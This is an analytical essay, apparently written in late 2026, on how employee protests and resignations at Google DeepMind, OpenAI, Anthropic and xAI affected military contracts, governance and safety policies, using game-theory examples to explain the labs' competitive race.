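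Pichai's efforts are good evidence that Dean could have made a serious threat in March, but not that Pichai would have given up the contract to keep him. Pichai could more easily have offered money, computing power or a new role, and would have given up the contract only if it was worth less to Google than Dean was.

In a note added to his essay, Turner wrote that Dean had honoured his pledge against autonomous weapons, but acknowledged that no public information connected Dean's departure with the deal. Even if Dean privately objected, leaving without saying so gave Google no reason to change the contract. He also left too late to influence the signing.

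### The people who said why they left

Turner couldn't bring himself to work after Google signed. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team before leaving in June. By July he knew of only one other person who had quit over the deal. This was René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, who said management had lost its moral compass. He had come to see leaving as "unavoidable", according to Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*.

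Sofia Liguori took longer to leave. She learned about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply Israel with cloud services, while on maternity leave. When she returned to DeepMind in August 2025, she wrote to her team about it and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she began posting news articles on internal channels and that the company deleted those containing the word "genocide".

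Liguori was one of more than 600 people who signed a letter to Pichai against the Pentagon deal. When the deal went through, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. She says she first tried hard to change the company from inside and left when that failed. People in the game act in the same order, although Google had little reason to fear losing an engineer who worked on electricity grids.

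The BBC reported in October that other DeepMind staff had left or were preparing to leave, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The known resignations came months apart, whereas Google's managers could see the 2018 protest growing over about three months. A resignation in October adds little to the pressure from one in June if most people have stopped paying attention in between.

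Liguori's resignation helped to change one policy. She had signed a lifelong promise not to criticise Google, and she broke it by speaking to journalists. She had been ready to be fired, but a lawsuit frightened her more. In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company wouldn't enforce the promise against former employees who criticised it, which will make it easier for future leavers in Britain to explain why they left. Google gave up this restriction on speech quickly, as OpenAI did with its exit agreements in 2024, but it kept its military contract.

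### The union at DeepMind

DeepMind's British employees have tried to gain leverage by organising. In April 2025, two months after Google dropped its limits on weapons, the Financial Times reported that about 300 London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. Staff voted to unionise in May 2026, days after the Pentagon announced its eight suppliers.

The timing fits Gehlbach's prediction that people organise when leaving becomes less attractive. But each step also followed a decision by Google that angered its staff, and they might have organised over it even if every rival had refused military work.

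Even a union with many members may find it hard to influence a company's contracts. British law can require an employer that resists a union to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over whom it sells to. A lawful strike must also be mainly about matters such as pay, working conditions or the duties of a job. A strike for the right to refuse military projects might qualify because it concerns people's duties, but a strike to make Google cancel the contract probably wouldn't.

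### What the Pentagon learned

In 2026, some Pentagon officials still hesitated to rely on Google because of the 2018 protest. Turner believes he added to their hesitation, since he had recruited Dean and several other signatories of the brief that worried the officials.

This is the clearest evidence that staff protest can affect the government through its suppliers. The protest made the government trust Google somewhat less, but it may also have led Google's managers to offer more generous terms, since a supplier known for backing out has to work harder to reassure its customer. Google did accept weaker limits than OpenAI, though nobody has shown that it did so for this reason.

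Emil Michael, the Pentagon under-secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, said the department would "never again" rely on a single AI provider, and described its agreements with eight companies as an answer to Anthropic. The immediate cause of the agreements was therefore a refusal by Anthropic's leaders, but having several suppliers also protects the military against staff revolts.

Contracts can protect a customer from employee pressure more directly. The 2021 Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular parts of the government, according to Breese. If staff persuaded Google to withdraw, the company would have to breach the contract and probably pay for doing so. Under the Pentagon contract, Google can't veto a lawful use, even one its employees find appalling.

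The way the military runs AI models also gives it some protection if a lab withdraws. In court, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might cut off its technology at any time because of the company's ideological views, Axios reported. Judge Lin found that Anthropic couldn't change or switch off a copy of Claude once it had delivered it. A lab that withdraws can refuse to supply its next model, but it has no technical means of taking back the last one. The military would feel the loss gradually, as its copy fell behind newer models.

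### Why Google held firm

The two protests differed in several ways that could have affected the result.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who signed the main letter | About 4,000 | About 600, later around 1,000 |
| Share of Alphabet's workforce | 5% | 0.3%, later 0.5% |
| Publicly known resignations over the contract | Nearly a dozen | A handful |
| Value | $9 million, expected to reach $250 million a year | Up to $200 million over two years, under a 2025 agreement |
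| What Google had to do to give way | Let the contract lapse | Refuse the Pentagon's terms |

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that job cuts had weakened employees' leverage. Alphabet cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and Google fired about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins against Project Nimbus. Fear of losing their jobs could explain why fewer people signed in 2026. This explanation is less convincing for DeepMind's leading researchers, whom rivals were trying to hire throughout the year.

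After Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to Laura Nolan. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues hadn't heard of the letter or even the contract, because Google never announced the contract to staff. So the number of signatures was small partly because many employees didn't know about the letter. But Turner found 250 signatories within DeepMind in a day or two, so people there could still organise quickly. The closures probably did more to stop the protest from spreading to the rest of the company than to stop it within DeepMind.

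Contract revenue explains little about Google's decisions. If Maven had reached $250 million a year, it would have equalled about 0.18% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.025% of Alphabet's revenue that year. Google had more to lose from refusing than the contract was worth, because refusing could have damaged its other business with the government.

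Fear of retaliation is a strong explanation for why Google didn't pull out late in the negotiations. By April, Google had watched the government try to cut Anthropic off from its customers, and the US government's antitrust cases against Google gave officials other ways to hurt it. But fear can't be the whole explanation, because Google had removed its limits on weapons a year earlier. On 26 February, the day before the government blacklisted Anthropic, Turner cited press reports that Google was already close to a classified deal and had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work.

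Google's leaders seem to have become more willing to do military work well before the Pentagon threatened anyone. They may have been responding to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, competition with China or the money their rivals were making. Employees' views may have changed for the same reasons. If so, fewer of them signed partly because fewer objected.

Google still turned down some military work. On 11 February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The withdrawal came a month after Hegseth's memo, with no public resignations and no known punishment. Reviewers can recognise a drone swarm as a weapon, but under a contract for any lawful use, Google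 may never learn about projects they would have rejected.

The similarity of rival employers' policies is a weak explanation for the protest's failure. Google employees who objected to autonomous weapons or mass surveillance could still apply to Anthropic, which paid well and was hiring fast. If many had been ready to move over the contract, Google should have worried about losing them. Either too few cared enough, or Google thought that losing them would hurt less than defying the government. In both cases, the protest failed for reasons other than a lack of alternative employers.

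Rivals' decisions may also have helped Google by making its contract less surprising. OpenAI and Google dealt with the same customer and faced the same threat in the same year. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the blacklisting, met a public outcry and promised to renegotiate. Google signed two months later on terms that lawyers considered weaker, yet drew less attention. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune thought the company hoped people had moved on and would accept such deals as normal. The order of signing can't explain the whole difference, because OpenAI also had more to fear from a consumer boycott and had announced its deal openly. But a protester at the third or fourth company to sign probably has more trouble getting outsiders to listen.

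## Departures from OpenAI, 2020 to 2025

The OpenAI employees who left or threatened to leave between 2020 and 2024 were mostly arguing about safety and who should run the company, rather than military work. Their alternatives to staying differed. In 2020, no existing lab suited the people who wanted to leave, so they founded Anthropic. In November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to the whole staff. The safety researchers who left in 2024 could go to Anthropic, but OpenAI could keep releasing products without them.

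### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's research director when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of the model behind ChatGPT. He left in late 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues, and they founded Anthropic the following year. He wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023).

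A Wall Street Journal account that To Vima republished describes worries about safety mixed with a long quarrel over power and credit. In 2017, OpenAI's leaders briefly discussed selling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work, to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason and considered quitting. In 2018, he was angry that colleagues had arranged to meet Barack Obama without telling him.

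OpenAI depended on Dario Amodei, which gave him some leverage. In 2018 he agreed to stay on the condition that co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would not be in charge, which Sam Altman promised. Later, Daniela Amodei offered to step down as co-leader of the language-model project rather than let Brockman join it, and Altman kept Brockman off. In 2019 Altman made Dario a vice president and promised him as much publicity as the founders got. These concessions all concerned who did which job, so OpenAI could grant them without changing what it built or sold.

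Near the end of 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he couldn't work with Brockman. He had also wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, according to a memo that Sutskever discussed under oath in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said his overall sense was that these conditions were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

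In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. Market companies, such as OpenAI, try to improve the world by selling useful products, while a public-good company would study the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal company was three parts public good to one part market. OpenAI could hardly have become such a company by changing a single policy, and its main rival, DeepMind, already belonged to Google.

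OpenAI parted from the group on friendly terms, at least in public, saying "We support their move" in a statement quoted in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. It hired Jan Leike, a researcher from DeepMind, to lead work on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. But it didn't become the kind of company Amodei had described. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman day 9* (2026) reports that Microsoft invested in OpenAI again in 2021 and put in another $10 billion in 2023.

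People still disagree about whether Anthropic restrained OpenAI. Anthropic's founders argued that researchers could study the dangers of the most capable models only if they had such models, and that a careful lab near the front could set standards for others to match. The best evidence for the claim about standards is the spread of safety frameworks, policies that say which dangers a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind the following May. The British government was also pressing labs for such policies before its AI summit in autumn 2023, so Anthropic's example was probably only part of the cause.

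Critics reply that Anthropic's founders had helped to start the race by scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then gave OpenAI another competitor. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The Atlantic later reported that word spread inside OpenAI that autumn that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, so OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch one of their own within weeks. They released ChatGPT on 30 November, and other companies rushed to catch up.

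The rumour probably changed the timing of the race more than its eventual speed. OpenAI already had the model it needed, and Google had built chatbots too. Objectors benefited most clearly later, when Anthropic gave people at other labs somewhere else to work.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had a duty to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity rather than to investors. In October 2023, Helen Toner, a director, co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying Claude's release and criticised how OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Sutskever, another director, testified that he had thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported removing her. Within weeks, both voted to fire Altman.

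Much of what we know about the firing comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury therefore never ruled on the merits of his claims.

Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. At the request of the independent directors, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that didn't favour the development of safe AGI. He sent it in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He relied heavily on accounts from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and didn't check them with the other people involved. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, Toner and two other directors, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, voted to fire Altman.

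Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he hadn't tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. OpenAI's new board had earlier hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI said the review had found a breakdown of trust, and that the old board hadn't acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. But Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

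Brockman resigned within hours, and The Information reported that three senior researchers followed. Murati and other executives then told the directors that the executive team would quit unless they explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The directors were still in place on Monday, when employees began signing a letter in which they threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too, even though he was a director. Altman was chief executive again by late Tuesday, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

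### Why the threat was so strong

No other threat to quit an AI lab has involved so large a share of the staff or worked so fast. The main reason was Microsoft's offer to hire everyone. A rival lab usually has a limited number of openings, and anyone who moves there leaves her colleagues behind. At Microsoft, an employee could expect to keep her boss and her team, and to do much the same work, because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and held a licence to its technology.

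Microsoft also announced its plans in public, so OpenAI's directors could read about the offer in the news, and they could count the signatures. The employers in the Danish wage study, by contrast, seemed to doubt that their workers would leave for distant jobs. Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that other companies, led by Salesforce, were also recruiting that weekend.

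Owning shares usually gives lab employees a reason to stay, but it gave OpenAI's staff a reason to protest when the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) called the sale "as good as dead" with Altman gone. Anyone who had planned to sell therefore stood to lose money by staying quietly. The sale was back on track once Altman returned.

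Some of the employees who threatened to leave for Microsoft were bluffing, at least about where they would go. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which relays interviews by Business Insider. Many would have preferred another AI start-up. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and one employee doubted that this would make up for the shares they would lose, according to Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*.

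Some OpenAI employees who thought they were bluffing when they threatened to join Microsoft may have had a better alternative than they knew, because Microsoft seems to have been serious about hiring them. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* reported from the trial that by the morning after Altman's firing, Microsoft had set up a subsidiary to hire OpenAI's employees and buy out their shares. The estimated cost was about $25 billion, or an average of about $32 million for each of the 770 employees. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had feared a mass departure and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or joining Google, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

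A bluff can work when the possible loss is large enough. If the directors valued keeping the staff 20 times as much as keeping Altman out, then by the rule from the earlier game between a researcher and a lab, they should have reinstated him when the chance of the staff leaving was above one in 20.

The directors hadn't foreseen the employees' reaction. Sutskever said he had expected them not to "feel strongly either way" about the firing. He later backed Altman's return, which he called "a Hail Mary", because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. When asked, he said he hadn't worried about losing his own shares.

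### A threat against the board

The staff's threat to resign might have failed if they had planned to quit without joining another company. When executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission, according to Sutskever. A director who thinks the world might be safer without the company has little reason to fear mass resignations. But Microsoft's offer to hire the staff meant that they would probably continue the same work at a company whose duty was to its shareholders. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us", according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*.

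The staff used their leverage to support a chief executive against a board that included people worried about safety, some of whom distrusted him. Quitting does not inherently favour caution. Employees can credibly demand whatever a good alternative employer would give them, and that weekend the best offer came from a company that wanted a continued supply of OpenAI's products.

On the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. It would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI less than three years earlier. Sutskever testified that the Amodeis joined a call about the merger and expressed excitement, but that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. He opposed the idea and recalled that Toner was the most supportive. He didn't know which side had approached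 the other first.

We can't credit the staff alone with Altman's return. Investors were also pressing for it, and one investment firm reportedly helped draft the employees' letter. Not every signature showed support for Altman. One employee told Business Insider that "Sam Altman is not the best CEO," but that millions of dollars were at stake. A commenter on *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* recalled people who signed because they felt overwhelming pressure, and guessed that they were a minority. If the commenter is right, the letter overstated how many employees would have left, but the directors had no way to tell who had signed under pressure.

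### The safety departures of 2024

Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. They had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. Sutskever later testified that the team had been doing "the most important work for the long term". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, but people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never got that much. OpenAI disbanded the team within days of the resignations and moved some of its members to other groups.

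Leike gave his reasons publicly, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about their priorities for some time. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Before the end of the month, Leike joined Anthropic to continue the same research.

Sutskever has never publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. When a lawyer asked why he had left, he said he'd had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He kept his OpenAI shares, which rose in value. Even if he left over safety, his answer didn't identify a policy for OpenAI to change.

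Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, left in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that by August only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of AGI remained. He didn't think those who left had coordinated, and said, "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." His own doubts began before November 2023, but the removal of the safety-focused directors that month had "sealed the deal".

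Kokotajlo's count includes some people who didn't leave in protest. John Schulman, a co-founder who left for Anthropic in August, said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and that OpenAI's leaders had supported such research. Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak for everyone who had left, though he suspected many shared his view that OpenAI wasn't ready for AGI.

Anthropic was hiring, did similar research and paid well, so these researchers' threats to leave should have been credible. Unlike the staff in November 2023, however, they were not indispensable to OpenAI. The company did lose useful expertise, because work on long-term safety had also produced some of the best methods for making today's chatbots behave. But it could keep improving and selling ChatGPT with half its long-term safety researchers gone, and it hired a chief financial officer and a chief product officer in the same months.

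Many people in AI would not have seen the departures as a warning. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, three of the field's best-known researchers, thought fears of AI threatening humanity were overblown. Managers who agreed with them would have seen the resignations more as a change of research priorities than as a loss of safety.

Kokotajlo also worried about the employees who stayed. He said the majority's opinion and employees' own incentives shape what a company considers reasonable, so each lab tends to conclude that humanity would benefit if that lab won the race. Each time a critic leaves, that conclusion becomes a little harder to challenge from inside the company.

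### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, including four current employees who signed anonymously, and two were from Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that labs knew far more than outsiders about the dangers of their systems but had only weak obligations to share that information, so employees were among the few people who could hold them to account.

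The letter asked every lab to accept four principles. A lab would not stop people from criticising it over risks, or take away money that critics had already earned. It would give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It would support a culture of open criticism. It would not punish people for publishing confidential information about risks if other channels had failed.

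These demands would make it safer to speak up without making it easier to find another job. They would therefore be just as useful if all the labs were racing in the same way. The signatories also addressed all the labs at once, so no lab would have had to accept more criticism than its rivals.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" was crucial. It already had an anonymous hotline for staff, and two weeks before the letter it had dropped its threat to cancel departing employees' shares. In October it published its policy on raising concerns. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that no other leading lab had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did not promise to protect people who disclosed confidential information to the public.

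### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI set up a safety and security committee in May 2024, with Altman as one of its members. In September it made the committee independent of management, under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it the power to delay a release. This is the most substantial change to follow the departures, though criticism from outside the company may also have contributed to it, and the committee might not use its power.

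The company didn't restore the Superalignment team, and in October it broke up another group, which had studied whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI. It also opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated the most powerful models. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former researcher, wrote to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's complaints did "not seem in good faith". OpenAI said that they had misrepresented its position and that it preferred federal rules. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

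Former employees had more success, or at least better timing, when they opposed OpenAI's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. In April 2025, 12 of them asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit. One of them, Todor Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic, declared that OpenAI's founding charter had been "a smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Much of Markov's savings was in OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. This makes him a more believable critic, though he also worked for a competitor.

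OpenAI answered that its nonprofit would remain and that its business was taking the same legal form as xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". It implied that people who had accepted this form at their new employer could hardly object to it at their old one. But the former employees' brief was mainly about the nonprofit's control of the business, which the new legal form wouldn't guarantee.

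In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. It credited talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Former employees had helped make the public case for nonprofit control, but the attorneys general could have blocked the plan to end it. The restructuring that followed still removed the limit on Microsoft's returns.

### Steven Adler's "really bad equilibrium"

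Steven Adler led safety research and programmes at OpenAI and left in late 2024 after four years. On 27 January 2025 he announced his departure and called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble". He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and that the labs were "stuck in a really bad equilibrium". He argued that even if one lab wanted to be responsible, others could cut corners to catch up, which pushed all of them to go faster.

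In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing their choice alone. Suppose two labs each decide whether to test their models carefully or to rush. The table shows what one lab gets.

| | Other lab is careful | Other lab rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This lab is careful | 3 | 0 |
| This lab rushes | 4 | 1 |

Each lab does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and get 1, although both would get 3 if they were careful. Now suppose some researchers would leave a rushing lab for a careful one, and losing them lowers a lab's payoff by 2. If both labs start out careful, neither gains by rushing, because it would get 2 instead of 3. But if both are already rushing, the researchers have no careful lab to join, so they stay. A lab that slowed down alone would get 0 instead of 1, unless the researchers it attracted were worth more than 1 to it.

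Adler hoped that labs would be candid about the "real safety regs" needed to stop the race, and didn't ask OpenAI to slow down alone. In the example, a fine of 2 on any lab that rushes would make care the better choice whatever its rival did, because a lab that rushed would pay the fine even if its rival rushed too.

On the day of Adler's announcement, American technology shares were falling because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had apparently matched the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI has long argued that releasing models step by step gives society time to adapt. That March, it asked the US government to override state AI laws, arguing in part that they would help China catch up.

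In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to account for the pressure that Adler had described. Under the new version, OpenAI might relax its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the decision publicly. A researcher who objected to this clause would have found a similar one at Anthropic. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small.

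## Safety protests across the labs in 2026

The clause about competitors that Anthropic adopted in 2024 was an exception to a larger promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had promised to pause developing and releasing models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the models became more dangerous. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

### How alike the safety frameworks have become

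Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective-action problem. If one lab paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from the stricter measures it thinks every lab should take, and writes of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

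On the day Anthropic published the new policy, which moved it closer to its rivals on safety, Pete Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum over military terms. Anthropic refused two days later, setting itself apart from its rivals on military contracts.

A clause about competitors in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk and it keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

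Google considers rivals' safeguards when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that if other models are equally capable and have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google also argues that some protections will work for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

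Marginal risk is the extra danger that one more model adds. Suppose a model without safeguards would raise the chance of a catastrophic attack by 2 percentage points if it were the only one, but by 0.1 points if four others were already available. Each of the five labs could call its own contribution small once the others had released their models, even though together they had created the whole danger. Employees use the same replacement excuse when they say that someone else would do their job if they quit.

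The frameworks still differ in what they require. OpenAI has kept a rule that it will "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities, but only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and its leaders can make that decision without the internal safety group that advises them. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the critical level in cybersecurity, and it released the model within days. It had said in August that it was preparing a new version of the framework.

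Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with two conditional promises about models that could automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay such a model until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay its own models until it has done so. Anthropic says it would also consider pausing in other cases.

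Conditional promises could get two labs out of the bad equilibrium that Steven Adler described. If each promised to be careful as long as the other was, and each could see what the other was doing, neither would have to rush in self-defence. But the condition gets harder to meet with more competitors. If a lab has four rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of being demonstrably careful, the chance that all four are is only 41%.

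Outside scrutiny also varies by company. Anthropic commits to publishing regular risk reports and asking independent experts to review those on its most capable models. A critique of Google's policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the policy's governance section thin and finds that it relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Staff rights also differ between labs. Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Until July 2026, all its staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to see its complete risk reports. Since then, it has shown the complete reports to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to other staff with ordinary clearance. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results, with limits on very sensitive information.

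None of these three labs promises to stop even if its competitors carry on, so a researcher who wants that promise can't get it by moving between them. She might still move to Anthropic to see more of the evidence or to criticise more freely. The labs have converged more on how they respond to competition than on how they treat employees who worry about safety.

### The resignations of February

Several senior people left Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI within one week in February. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a resignation letter about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI and constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and he planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned because ChatGPT was beginning to carry advertisements, and announced her decision in the New York Times.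 OpenAI promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig expected the revenue to create "strong incentives to override its own rules".

Hitzig objected to a policy that OpenAI could reverse and a rival could easily reject. Sharma's concerns were so broad that it is hard to say what Anthropic could have offered him, and he wasn't looking for a better lab. He left, and later that month Anthropic still dropped its promise to pause.

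Two of xAI's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left in the same week, which meant that half of the company's founders had gone. Both men posted friendly public messages, though Elon Musk suggested that he had pushed them out. Neither message was a protest about safety, so a count of that week's departures would overstate how many people left in protest.

### A letter from staff at several labs

In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They called for tools to slow automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building its successors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

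Managers can tell employees who want their own lab to slow down that a less careful rival would overtake it, but this doesn't answer people who want every lab to slow down together. The letter therefore suited labs with similar policies better than a demand on one employer would have. Executives could also welcome it more easily, because a lab can support the development of such tools without delaying its next model.

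### Coxon had already changed labs

Jacob Coxon resigned in early September after three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully understood the stakes for civilisation. Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he said, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected every rival to behave worse.

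Coxon's career resembles that of Hirschman's dissatisfied customer, who switches firms and finds the same fault. He may have had other reasons for leaving OpenAI, but by September he had worked at two of the leading labs and could compare them. Moving to a third would have made sense only if he thought it was staying out of the race.

Coxon's resignation worked better as a public signal than as a loss of labour. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders already wanted regulation, so Coxon mainly gave him an occasion to act.

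The colleagues who publicly backed Coxon ran safety teams at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Samuel Marks, who leads another team, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees were more worried than junior ones. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

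Hubinger and Marks were heard without resigning, and their seniority made it hard to dismiss Coxon as an eccentric. But people who agree that their employer may help cause human extinction, and keep working there, also give its managers reason to think they are unlikely to resign. Someone who believes that a worse lab would otherwise take the lead has a reason to stay however dangerous the work becomes.

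Governments use the same argument about one another. On the day Coxon's news broke, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

### How much researchers changed OpenAI

OpenAI provides the best evidence that researchers can restrain a lab even when its rivals are racing too. Curi reported that by October some researchers had become nearly as influential as Sam Altman or Dario Amodei in the debate over AI safety and regulation. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain the best researchers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company in Washington.

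An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, welcoming the internal debate but saying the company's policy positions ultimately depended on what it was seeing in its own technology and how fast that technology was advancing. The correct explanation may vary from one decision to the next.

The employees who said they had helped win OpenAI's support for bills in Illinois and California may be right, but the company backed the California bill only at the last minute. Curi also reported that labs had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. A company that expects a bill to pass loses little by endorsing it. In September, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in other states, including Massachusetts. Expected regulation therefore seems at least as good an explanation for OpenAI's support as pressure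 from staff, though researchers may have decided the matter when executives were unsure.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry. Some researchers had openly criticised the group. This is the clearest success for staff, because no regulator had asked Brockman to stop and the donation was not connected to any safety incident. Public anger at AI may also have made the group less attractive to him.

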